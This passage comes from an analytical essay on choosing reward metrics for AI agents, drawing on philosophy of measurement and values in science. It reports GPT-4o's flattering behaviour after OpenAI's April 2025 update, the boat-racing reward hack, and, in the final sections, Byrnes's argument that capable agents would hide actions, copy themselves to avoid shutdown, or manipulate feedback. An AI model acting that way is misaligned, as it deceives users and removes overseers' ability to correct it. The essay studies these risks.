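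Measuring even an apparently simple quantity requires decisions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, consider a person's height. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. Income is a convenient proxy, but it would place an artist with a large inheritance and few sales far too low.

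Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when nothing has changed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) compares poor validity to statistical bias and poor reliability to variance. The gap b in a proxy is a failure of validity. The paper also notes that reliability problems are well documented where the target comes from subjective human ratings. Replacing raters with instruments may fix those problems without improving validity.

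Jacobs and Wallach describe several kinds of evidence for validity, most of which are easy to apply to resting pulse as a measure of fitness. The measure should cover all of fitness, but it leaves out strength and balance (content validity). It should agree with an established measure, such as a treadmill test (convergent validity). It should not respond to unrelated things, but beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, slow the pulse without making anyone fitter (discriminant validity). It should also help predict other things that fitness affects, such as whether the user can climb four flights of stairs without stopping (predictive validity). Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree.

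This work separates deciding what a concept means from deciding how to measure it. If everyone agrees that fitness means stamina, then whether resting pulse or a treadmill test measures it better is mostly a factual question that researchers can test. But if one person means stamina and another means being able to live independently at eighty, better data won't settle which of them the agent should serve. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction about fairness. They argue that many disputes that appear to be about formulas are really about values, and that people should openly treat them that way.

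So the critics are wrong if they claim that every part of choosing a metric is a value judgement, but even the testable part depends partly on values. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares tests of AI systems with IQ tests, whose defenders point out that scores predict outcomes people consider important. Somebody has to decide which outcomes those are. In the stairs example, a coach might check a fitness measure against race times and a geriatrician against falls, and each could correctly report that a different measure was more valid.

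Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also discuss thick concepts, such as "health", which describe something and evaluate it at once. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so anyone who uses that definition to choose health measures also accepts a view of the good life.

Machine learning can make these decisions without anyone noticing, as when a designer trains a neural network to turn raw signals into a fitness score instead of writing a formula. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) shows why good predictions are not enough in such cases. Two thermometers that have each learned from data how to convert sensor readings into degrees could both pass the usual accuracy tests, yet disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. At least one of them would then not be reliably measuring temperature. In a case study with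 real sensor data, she found this kind of systematic disagreement between models that predicted about equally well.

For a learned reward, then, training data and design details can select one metric over another without anyone having compared the two metrics. The final step of the objection therefore needs a small correction. Something other than the measurements always selects the metric, but it may be an accident of training that nobody would endorse.

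### Where the criterion comes from

Silver and Sutton define prejudgement by when people determine the reward. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of how to train reasoning models with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead sort rewards by where the standard for judging an answer comes from and how often it can be reused.

They arrange training methods on a ladder with five levels. At the first level, people supply a judgement or a correct answer for each task. At the second, people put their criteria into a reusable evaluator, such as a scoring guide or a model trained on their ratings. At the third, the reward comes mainly from other evidence, such as the results of running a program or playing a game. At the top two levels, the system also generates its own tasks and environments.

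The two ways of sorting can classify the same method differently. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek-R1 as a success of learning from experience, but Yang and colleagues use it as an example of the bottom level, because every new problem needed a correct answer or a test. The check happens after the model answers, but whoever supplied the correct answer or test set the standard.

Yang and colleagues' middle level also includes rewards that need neither human judgement nor contact with the world. One method asks a model the same question many times and rewards the most common answer. This removes the rater, but a model that usually makes the same mistake will learn to make it more consistently. Independence from human judgement is therefore not enough to make a reward trustworthy, and Yang and colleagues treat a reward's cost, independence and validity as separate properties.

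They consider results from an environment better evidence than this, because those results do not come from the model itself. But they add that rewards based on such results are imperfect, since people may have written the tests, specified the goals or chosen the outcome to observe. This applies even to formal proof. Proof-checking software cannot confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant in ordinary language, so a prover can earn its full reward for correctly proving the wrong theorem.

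Even at the top of the ladder, people set the intent and the safety limits and check the results independently. The levels differ in how much people must keep supplying during training. Yang and colleagues say that the ladder does not measure how much human knowledge went into the system at the start.

### Fewer judgements with wider effects

Silver and Sutton can accept nearly all of this and still defend their proposal. Every way of training an agent needs some standard of better and worse. A trainer who scores an exercise plan from 0 to 10 also has to weigh sleep against fitness and this year against next, and she does it again for every plan she reads. If prejudging ends were a reason to reject grounded rewards, it would be an equally good reason to reject human ratings. To show that one method is worse, critics need to compare how many judgements each requires, who makes them and when,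 and how easily anyone can correct them.

Choosing a metric usually requires fewer human judgements than rating an agent's outputs. If 500 raters score 100,000 pieces of health advice, each score contains a judgement about which ends matter. A metric for the same agent might need a dozen decisions about quantities, people, periods and weights. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay largely sympathetic to Silver and Sutton, accepts that a small amount of human guidance could in principle direct much more autonomous experience. But it objects that they don't explain which signal should dominate when two conflict, which someone has to decide when setting the weights.

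A metric is chosen before there is a particular plan to look at, which makes omissions harder to notice. A rater who reads a plan that takes a parent out of the house every evening may well wonder who is looking after the children. The metric's designer has to think of partners in general, without that prompt, and can easily fail to. The designer's team is also likely to be much smaller than the pool of raters, so fewer people have a chance to spot what is missing.

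An oversight in the metric affects everyone. If one of the 500 raters ignores the effects on partners, and each rater scores an equal share, this distorts at most 0.2 per cent of the scores. Other raters will sometimes disagree with her, so the organisers have a chance to find the problem. If the metric leaves partners out, every household facing the choice in the example gets programme A. The formula always gives the same answer to that choice, so the organisers have no disagreement to investigate. Ratings lose this advantage when the raters make the same oversight, which is likely if they all received the same instructions.

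A metric can be much easier to correct than a set of ratings. Suppose that complaints persuade the designer to raise the partner's weight from 0 to 0.5. Programme A's score falls from 6 to 1, B's stays at 2, and a computer can rescore every past case in minutes before the agent learns from the new totals. The organisers would have to ask people to read the advice again to make the same change to 100,000 ratings. But rescoring works only if somebody recorded the partner's fitness. If the designer counted only what the user's own device could measure, there are no old readings to reweight, and the agent will need another year of data from partners.

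## The view that a chosen metric can still be objective

Raising the partner's weight in the exercise example makes programme B overtake programme A, but it doesn't change anybody's fitness. This suggests a position between the defenders of grounded rewards and their critics. People make a value judgement when they choose what to count, but what they find need not depend on anyone's opinion. Philosophers and social scientists have argued over a similar position about their own research for more than a century.

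### Choosing the question and deciding the answer

The German sociologist Max Weber set out this position in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* in 1904, when he and his co-editors took over a journal that published both research and criticism of social policy. He had to explain how the two could belong in one scientific journal. He accepted that values direct a researcher's attention. Someone who studies poverty usually does so because it matters to them, and data alone could not tell them what is worth studying. But he thought that values should not decide what the researcher finds, and that a sound proof in social science should convince even a reader from a distant culture who rejects the ideals behind the research.

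Suppose a school uses an agent to teach Spanish and rewards it based on the students' exam marks. The school's values explain why it chose Spanish over music, and marks over enjoyment of Spanish films. The school then compares teaching methods to see which produces higher marks. If a fair comparison gives an average of 71 for students who learn the past tense first and 64 for the rest, even a parent who considers Spanish a waste of time has to accept those figures. The school's values would decide the result only if it skewed the comparison, for example by leaving out the low marks of students taught by its favourite method.

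Weber thought that science could also help people examine their goals. They can use it to work out whether a goal is achievable, what else pursuing it will cause, and whether their goals are consistent. But he wrote that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do." In the school's case, science might show that each student gives up an hour of music a week for the extra 7 marks, though it couldn't show whether the marks are worth the hour.

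He also did not think a compromise was more scientific. If one designer wants a weight of 0.5 on sleep and another wants 1, settling on 0.75 may end the argument, but the evidence supports 0.75 no better than it supports 0.5 or 1.

In a later essay, *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber remarked that a physician doesn't have to prove that prolonging life is always desirable. A cardiologist can find out whether a drug prolongs life without settling that question. Hammersley (2017) acknowledges that many social scientists now reject Weber's ideal of neutrality, but he thinks the ideal is mostly sound and blames misreadings for much of the opposition.

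### Meeting a standard and approving of it

A common criticism of Weber is that many descriptions already contain a judgement. Nobody can report that a guard was cruel, for example, without condemning the guard. *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), by the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, answers this by separating two things that people call value judgements. A biologist who concludes that an animal is anaemic has compared its red blood cells with a standard, which Nagel called a characterising judgement. A biologist who adds that anaemia is bad for the animal has made an appraising judgement. The appraising judgement depends on the characterising one, but the biologist can characterise the animal as anaemic without appraising its condition.

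Characterising can still be difficult. The normal number of red blood cells varies with age and altitude, so the biologist has to use some discretion in borderline cases. But deciding whether the animal fits the standard doesn't require any view about whether fitting it is good.

In the school's case, "Maria scored 72 and passed" is a characterising judgement, and "it is good that Maria passed" is an appraising one. An examiner who thinks the syllabus is badly outdated can still mark Maria's paper correctly. When the school's software gives the agent +1 for her pass, it only compares her score with the pass mark. A designer made the appraisal earlier, by deciding that a pass should earn +1. Changing the reward to -1 would not make any statement about who had passed less true.

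Nagel granted that words such as "cruel" usually both describe and evaluate. He pointed out that physicists also use such words, as when they call a pump inefficient. They can still state how much water the pump moves for a given amount of energy without criticizing it.

Some exam marks are harder to separate in this way. If the marking guide awards ten points for "communicating effectively", the examiner has to describe the student's Spanish and praise it at the same time. The school could instead award the points for answering follow-up questions without long pauses. Two examiners with different tastes would agree more often, but the school would still have decided that pauses matter.

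Nagel supported the usual advice that researchers should state their values openly, but doubted it would be enough, because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. He relied more on criticism from other researchers with different commitments. A metric that a company keeps to itself gets none of that criticism.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Weber and Nagel allow that a researcher can decide from the evidence alone whether a claim is true. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is impossible. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free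 of defects.

The same problem arises whenever a metric turns a measurement into a success or a failure. Suppose the school wants to reward its agent for each student who can hold a conversation in Spanish. An exam score is only evidence of that. Let p be the probability that a student with a given score really can hold a conversation. Let F be the harm of counting a student who can't, and M the harm of failing to count one who can. Counting the student as a success does less expected harm when

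(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F/(F + M)

Suppose that, in past years, half of the students who scored 50 could hold a conversation, and so could 90 per cent of those who scored 75. If the students are preparing for a holiday, the two mistakes may be about equally bad. The formula then requires p to be above 0.5, so the pass mark should be about 50. If they are training as hospital interpreters, passing someone who can't follow a patient might be nine times as bad as failing someone who can. In that case p must be above 0.9, so the pass mark should be about 75. A student who scores 60 earns the agent a reward in the holiday class but not in the interpreters' class, although the exam and the past records are the same.

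Rudner considered the objection that scientists could report the probability and let other people decide what to do about it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. He is right that a decision remains, since the school has to decide how many past students it needs before it trusts its own figures. But reporting the probability makes a difference, because the holiday class and the interpreters' class can then use the same figures and set their own pass marks.

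The designer could also drop the pass mark and reward the agent for every mark gained. An improvement from 45 to 55 would then earn as much as one from 70 to 80, which might suit the holiday class but makes little sense for interpreters. The seriousness of different mistakes would still affect the reward through how much each extra mark earns.

Nagel considered this kind of argument using his own example, in which three out of a hundred guinea pigs fall gravely ill after eating a new batch of medicine. He agreed that any rule for deciding whether to sell the medicine involves weighing lives against money. But he denied that all research is like this, since a physicist choosing between two hypotheses about atoms may have nothing at stake except getting the answer right. Even if he is right about physics, his reply doesn't help the designer of a reward, because an agent acts on its reward and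 errors in the reward can affect the people it deals with.

*Can the science of well-being be objective?* (Alexandrova, 2018) describes how the philosopher Heather Douglas has revived Rudner's argument. If a drug may cause heart attacks, for example, fairly weak evidence can be enough to accept that it does. Douglas allows values to directly guide the choice of topic and method, but after that they may only help to manage uncertainty, and wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

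Douglas's rule allows the school to set a high pass mark for interpreters because mistakes in hospitals are dangerous, but not to add marks to a student's paper because the examiner likes the student. So Rudner and Douglas show that values affect more than the choice of question. But those values affect the result at a point where everyone can see them, and once the pass mark is 75, it is a fact that Maria's 72 falls short.

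### Claims that contain a value judgement

Alexandrova studies the science of well-being, where defining what researchers measure involves a value judgement. For instance, psychologists report that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. This claim is empirical and needs data to support it, but it also requires a view of what it is for someone's life to go well. Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement.

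Alexandrova describes three definitions of well-being in psychology: a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice of definition can change the result. She cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reporting that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later data might overturn that finding, but researchers would still need to say which of the two they had measured. An agent rewarded for its user's well-being might therefore recommend a better-paid job under one definition and advise against it under another.

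Nagel's distinction suggests a remedy, which is for researchers to claim only that if well-being is life satisfaction, then a high income improves it. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study, since nobody can study them all. She adds that such choices keep coming up during the research. In the school's exam, for example, someone has to decide whether a misspelt answer counts in a listening test and whether a dyslexic student gets extra time. She also thinks that scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment essential to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

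Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional form. Researchers might choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, and they need no view on whether it is the best one. Whoever is responsible for choosing the definition can ask the psychologists what they know about orphans. A reader of the conditional claim can see which definition the finding depends on.

Peters's solution works well for a research paper, which can report one result for each definition, but not for an agent that has to tell the user whether to take the job. The agent's designer can write down what would follow from each definition, but someone has to choose one definition, or a weighted mixture of them, before training begins.

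Alexandrova is more concerned with how people make that choice. She sees two dangers. One is imposition, in which researchers adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, in which they don't notice that they have adopted any view at all. She quotes a UK Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

She proposes three rules. Researchers should first make their value judgements explicit and acknowledge the alternatives. Next, they should check whether the result is the same under the competing definitions. If it is, as when one exercise programme is better on every measure, they can stop. If the result changes, they should put the choice to a public discussion that includes experts on the competing definitions, the people who do the measuring, the officials who will use the results, and a representative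 sample of those affected. Her model is the UK statistics office's public consultation on its measure of national well-being between 2010 and 2012.

A measure that survives this process has what Alexandrova calls procedural objectivity. The process is open and no single group can take it over, so people have some reason to trust the values behind the measure. Weber calls a finding objective if someone who rejects the values can still verify it, but Alexandrova also requires the values themselves to have stood up to criticism. She admits that the discussions would be expensive and might not work.

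Peters thinks her standard for objectivity is too demanding. In his view, researchers could choose an obscure theory of well-being, consult nobody, and still produce objective knowledge about well-being as that theory defines it. The public might object to such research on moral grounds, but its findings would be no less objective. His distinction is useful for rewards, because a metric can give accurate results even if nobody had the right to impose it.

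### Grading some of the proposed quantities

Silver and Sutton list distance, error rates and productivity as possible rewards, but their definitions involve very different amounts of judgement. One way to compare them is to ask how far two competent people could disagree about each metric's value if they agreed on all the facts but cared about different things.

| Quantity | Judgement in the definition | What the two people could dispute |
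|---|---|---|
| Distance | Almost none | Nothing, once they know which two points and which route |
| Tensile strength | Very little | Which test conditions matter for the intended use |
| Error rate | Some | What counts as an error, and whether all errors are equally bad |
| Exam results | A good deal | What to test, how to mark it, and where to put the pass mark |
| Productivity | Little to a great deal | Which outputs count, and how much each is worth |
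| Health | A great deal | Which conditions are good, and which matter most |

Measuring distance requires conventions. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) describes the conventions for measuring a child's height: the child stands straight and barefoot, with heels flat on the floor. The paper concludes that all measurement is "value-laden", meaning that it depends partly on people's motivations and perspectives. This is true in that broad sense, since somebody wanted to know the child's height. But the conventions don't imply that being tall is good, so a claim about height isn't mixed in Alexandrova's sense.

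Measuring tensile strength also requires conventions about temperature and pulling speed, because both can change the load at which a sample breaks. An engineer who builds ovens and one who builds bridges could prefer different tests, but they would agree on the result of each test. The goal that Silver and Sutton attach to tensile strength, "a stronger material", is more open to dispute, since a material that is hard to break may still bend too easily.

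The plain error rate treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a value judgement that most doctors would reject. If 10 of 1,000 people screened are ill, a test that declares everyone healthy makes 10 errors, a rate of 1 per cent. A second test that finds all 10 patients but raises 30 false alarms has an error rate of 3 per cent. An agent rewarded for a low error rate would choose the first test, which is useless. If a missed illness counts as more than three false alarms, the second test scores better.

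Exam results depend on the exam's purpose. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li write that Binet and Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify students with learning difficulties. During the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. People with these two purposes can reasonably want different questions. But once the questions and marking guide are fixed, someone marking a multiple-choice paper has almost nothing to judge.

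Productivity is output divided by what went into producing it, such as hours of work. In a factory that makes identical screws, it is nearly as simple to measure as distance. It is harder to measure in a hospital ward, where whether a nurse who spends twenty minutes comforting a frightened patient has produced anything valuable depends on what the hospital counts as output. Ralph and colleagues note that productivity is just one part of job performance, and that a new way of running meetings might improve teamwork without making anyone more productive, though someone who counted teamwork as an output would say that it had raised productivity.

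Health involves the most judgement of the six. A blood count or a resting pulse involves very little, which is why Nagel could use anaemia as a clear case. Combining such readings into a verdict on the whole person is harder. Suppose a drug lets a man with arthritis walk without pain but leaves him drowsy all afternoon. His doctor can measure the pain and the drowsiness separately, but whether he is healthier depends on how much each matters in his life.

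Designers could avoid some of these disputes by rewarding only quantities near the top of the table, but this would widen the gap between the measurement and what people care about, which is the problem of construct validity again. A low grade also doesn't determine whether a quantity should be rewarded. Distance contains almost no judgement, but a taxi company still makes a choice when it rewards an agent for the distance its cars travel, and its passengers may resent that choice.

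### What this view concedes and what it denies

Anyone who defends the objectivity of a chosen metric has to concede the objection's main point, that the people who choose the metric judge which consequences are good. According to Rudner's argument, they also choose the thresholds. For quantities such as health, they choose the definition too.

On this view, the results can be objective even though people chose the metric. Once the exam, the marking guide and the pass mark are settled, one way of teaching earns the agent more reward than another, and even people who dislike the exam can check this. They can also discover that the designers were wrong about which method would work. They can check much less about a rater's score for a lesson plan, because the score mixes a forecast with a preference.

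But a result isn't worth wanting just because people can check it. A parent can agree that the agent raised the average mark from 64 to 71 and still send her daughter to a school that teaches more music.

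## The view that users and feedback can set the metric

Silver and Sutton suggest that the user of an AI agent could change its metric. She would say what she wants at the start and later report whether she likes the results, so no designer would have to decide in advance which quantities the metric includes and how to weight them.

### How the two-level reward scheme works

Their sketch has four steps:

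1. The user states a broad goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and puts out a single number, the reward. For the fitness goal, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to maximise that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and a training procedure adjusts the network in response.

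The last two steps then repeat for as long as she uses the agent.

Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, which puts one maximisation problem inside another. Let g be the stated goal, xₜ the signals from period t, and θ the adjustable settings of the reward network. At the lower level, the agent looks for the way of acting, π, with the largest expected total reward:

π*(θ) = the π that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r(g, xₜ; θ)]

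At the upper level, the training procedure looks for settings θ that lead the agent to act in ways the user likes. If S(π) is her satisfaction when the agent acts in way π, the procedure tries to maximise S(π*(θ)).

Silver explained the idea to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. If someone says they want to be healthier, the system might begin by rewarding a lower resting heart rate. If they later say they also care about their anxiety, the system combines heart rate with a measure of anxiety.

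An invented example shows how this could change the agent's advice. Plan P lowers the user's pulse by 6 beats a minute but raises her score on an anxiety questionnaire by 3 points. Plan Q lowers her pulse by 4 beats and her anxiety score by 1 point. If the network rewards only the fall in pulse, the agent recommends P. She tries it and reports that she is unhappy. Suppose the network now deducts v for each point of added anxiety and adds v for each point removed. P then scores 6 − 3v and Q scores 4 + v, so the agent switches to Q if v is above 0.5. She never had to specify v, or even think about anxiety before she felt it.

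Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a lot of learning in this way. A wearable device that records a user's pulse every minute produces 525,600 readings a year, while a weekly satisfaction report produces 52 answers.

But so few answers leave much of the metric undetermined. If the network combines a hundred signals, each with its own weight, many different sets of weights will fit 52 reports equally well, even if every report is accurate. The designer has to give the training procedure some other basis for choosing among them, such as what other users have said or a general preference for small weights.

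### Correcting a metric after its consequences appear

Fry raised the danger that an agent minimising her resting heart rate would do best by bringing it to zero. Silver replied that the system should use human input at the upper level, so that a user who started to feel uncomfortable could say so and the reward would change.

Silver applied the same reasoning to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He argued that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect that the paperclips were causing distress and switch to pursuing a different combination of signals. He added that "we're not there yet" and that he didn't claim to have the answers.

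Silver and Sutton also claim in the chapter that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward function gradually. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They concede that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

This answers part of the objection about prejudgement, because the user decides much of what counts as good after the agent has acted, when she knows what she has given up for a slower pulse. People often learn what they care about this way, and a designer who had to fix the weights beforehand couldn't have used that knowledge.

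The correction works best when harm builds up slowly and the user can recover from it. She has time to complain if her pulse drifts down from 60 to 45 and she feels dizzy, but not if the agent recommends a drug that stops her heart. A responsive metric therefore doesn't remove the need for a cautious doctor's veto.

### Satisfaction is also a metric

Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's one overall reward, and the combination of pulse, sleep and other signals as an intermediate reward that the system constructs to earn it. On this reading, the weights on pulse and sleep are only a means to user satisfaction. But measuring satisfaction still requires choosing a period, a population and weights, as measuring fitness did.

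The period matters because people's feelings about the same decision change. Suppose an agent can either press a smoker to quit or ease off. If it presses him, he rates his satisfaction at 3 out of 10 after two weeks, when he is irritable, and at 9 after six months. If it eases off, he gives 6 and then 4. When the later rating counts δ times as much as the earlier one, pressing him scores higher if

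3 + 9δ > 6 + 4δ, or δ > 0.6

A designer who collects only the two-week ratings has set δ to zero, and the agent will learn to ease off.

If only the user receives the satisfaction survey, her partner's views affect the reward only when she cares about them or hears enough complaints. An agent that serves many users also needs a rule for combining their reports. One person's 6 may express as much contentment as another's 9, but a simple average treats the first person as less satisfied.

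The designer could let users decide when to answer and whom else to ask. But the users would have to express that decision at a particular time, and somebody would have to choose which users to consult. Adding a third level of decisions would raise the same questions again.

A defender can reply that this regress does little harm if it ends in a choice that people can understand. "Ask him again after six months" is easier to discuss than a hundred numerical weights, and it leaves more of the decision to the person affected. These are advantages over a metric that a designer fixes alone. But a mistake in how the system collects or weighs feedback will affect everything that the feedback controls.

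### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, and that which signals it chooses and how it weights them shape how a model behaves. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For a late April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

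The updated model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs data and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the shift larger.

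Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

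OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, says that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The account also says that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI planned to offer a choice of personalities and was exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on the default.

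The episode is an imperfect test of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Users usually give a thumbs-up before anyone knows whether the advice worked, and OpenAI, not the users, decided how much these ratings should count. Neither account reports a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, which would show how much the ratings contributed. But the case shows what can happen when a system uses satisfaction as a reward and measures it too early.

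It also provides some evidence for Silver's claim about correction, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But to do so, the company overruled some of its feedback and judged the model against its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. If OpenAI had simply maximised approval in the pre-launch trial, it would have kept the update.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle what people want

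Someone might click thumbs-up on flattery because she wants flattery, or because she wants honest advice and has mistaken the flattery for it. OpenAI acted on something like the second explanation, but the clicks fit both equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They examine inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what reward a person is pursuing from what she does. A designer might hope to use these methods to set a metric without asking the user anything.

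They describe a person with two unknowns. Her reward function R represents what she wants, and her planner p turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and lapses included. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation. To explain her behaviour, the observer has to find a planner and a reward such that

p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her policy π. Then p(R) = π for any reward function R, so every possible reward is compatible with everything she does.

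For example, imagine that the user of a fitness agent eats a biscuit every evening although there is an apple beside it. At least three explanations predict this perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The biscuit | Takes the option she wants most | Eats the biscuit |
| To avoid the biscuit | Takes the option she wants least | Eats the biscuit |
| Neither more than the other | Follows a habit | Eats the biscuit |

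Watching her for another year won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and it is tempting to reject it because the first is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity isn't enough. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Take any pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour, and define −p as the planner that does with each reward whatever p would do with its negative. Then

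(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair predicts the same actions, and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. A preference for short programs therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Degenerate explanations like the habit are a worse problem, because they require hardly any information beyond the behaviour itself. A realistic account would also have to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that separated people's real preferences from such effects would need to include many facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the realistic account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, although they argue for this informally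 and call it a conjecture.

Mistakes about someone's reward can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent achieves and the most it could have achieved. A theorem shows that whatever an agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. If the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, it can't rule out that one. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that such large mistakes are likely.

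The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. People must therefore already share some of these assumptions, and a system that had them might be able to learn the rest from data.

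Silver and Sutton's scheme mostly asks users what they want instead of inferring it from their habits, but answering a question is also behaviour. When a user types 8, the system has to assume that she understood the scale and meant what she typed. This assumption is usually safe, but less so for the smoker in his second week, or for someone who has just read a flattering answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which the order of survey questions changed the values people reported. Users can supply most of the information about what they want, but the designer still has to decide when to take it at face value.

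### Agents that plan around correction

So far, the agent has allowed its users to correct it. Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a sufficiently capable agent would not. He describes the usual way of fixing a learning agent as a loop in which designers train it, see what it does and, if that isn't what they wanted, turn it off, change the reward and try again. When an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course, its designers could add rewards for passing checkpoints along the route. OpenAI made a similar correction when it withdrew its update.

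Byrnes expected in 2025 that this loop would keep working for a while and that companies would make a lot of money from it. He thinks it will fail once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world. Such an agent will plan around a possible correction, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its actions, or copy itself to another computer so that nobody can turn it off.

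The choice between plans P and Q shows where the motive could come from. Under the original reward, P earns 6 and Q earns 4. If the user complains, the network will change and the agent will switch to Q. An agent that judges the future by its original reward therefore loses 2 if she complains, and can avoid that loss by keeping her from noticing or reporting her anxiety.

A designer could build the agent to care about satisfaction itself, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote. The agent would then have no reason to defend the original weights, but it would have one to influence the reports. Byrnes replies that such an agent could score higher by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing the people.

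He also doesn't think that adjusting the weights would help, because he believes that every reward function in the space Silver and Sutton describe, which he calls a "snake pit", leads to dangerous behaviour. An agent rewarded for its user's sleep could drug her, and one rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. These examples make his claim plausible for several of the signals that Silver and Sutton list, but they don't prove it for every combination. He believes that a safe reward function probably exists outside the space they describe.

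Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of the risk. They write that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene by default, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They add that agents that depart from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret, which would make a hidden plan harder to find. They argue, though, that an agent could recognise when it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. Byrnes would accept that it could recognise this, but doubts that the reward would make it want to respond as its users hoped.

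A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that someone sympathetic to Silver might concede that the chapter's sketch is insufficient, but argue that researchers will be able to improve it step by step before any AI system can do irreparable damage. The commenter regards this as the central point of disagreement. Byrnes replies that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one.

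Another commenter suggests that human feedback would prevent the problems in Byrnes's examples, because an agent whose values are still forming would be too weak to force anyone to approve of it, and its attempts would earn negative feedback. Byrnes compares this to claiming that AlphaZero, having learned early on that losing its queen is bad, could never discover a good queen sacrifice. The comparison isn't perfect, since AlphaZero can try a sacrifice in millions of practice games, while an agent that makes a clumsy attempt to manipulate its user may well get caught. But Byrnes is thinking of future agents that can succeed at a new kind of plan on the first attempt, as people did with the moon landing.

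Byrnes is optimistic about feedback in the shorter term. He suggests in the same discussion that people could reward an agent by pressing a button only when they were sure they wouldn't regret it, and could undo the reward if they did. This would deal with much of the problem of period, and he expects it to work until the agent can seize the button.

If he is right, the initial metric matters much more than Silver and Sutton suggest. Their scheme makes prejudgement of ends tolerable by letting users revise it, but an agent that can prevent revision would make a provisional choice of weights permanent.

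### Computing the trade-offs before choosing

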